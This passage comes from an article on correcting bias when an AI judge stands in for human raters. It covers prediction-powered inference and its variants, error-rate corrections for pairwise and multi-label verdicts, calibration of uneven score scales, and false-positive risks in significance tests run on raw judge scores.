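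On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods (a typical error about 5% smaller). Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% (a typical error about 16% smaller). The gains were largest with few labels. The team's theory covers fixed error rates rather than ranges, and shows that with enough data, the lasting bias from a wrong rate outweighs the reduction in variance.

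### Preferences and scores

All these corrections also work for a pairwise judge that always names a winner. "People prefer A" becomes the positive class, and θ becomes A's true win rate. Allowing ties adds a third label. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can handle more than two labels by using a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each true label, but the number of error rates required rises from two with two labels to six with three and 20 with a 5-point scale. Lee and colleagues note that such a correction may need extra assumptions to be stable.

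PPI extends to scores more easily. Suppose the judge gives the shop's 1,000 test replies an average score of 3.9 out of 5. On the calibration set, the judge's scores average 3.8 and human scores average 3.3. PPI subtracts this half-point difference from 3.9, giving an estimate of 3.4.

Subtracting an average difference gives a less precise estimate than it could if the judge's scale is uneven, for example if people rate the replies it scores 2 and 3 about the same but rate those it scores 5 much higher than those it scores 4. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the average human score for each score the judge gives, apply these averages to all the replies, and use the calibration set to correct any remaining bias. In simulations with an uneven scale, this gave narrower intervals than PPI or PPI++, and the intervals from all three methods contained the true average about as often as they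 should.

Results can still need correcting when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because less random noise makes it easier for a small bias to reach significance. Arawjo's software, evalstats, includes PPI versions of nine common tests, some of which use only the order of the scores. It requires at least 15 human labels because it is hard to keep the corrections reliable with fewer.
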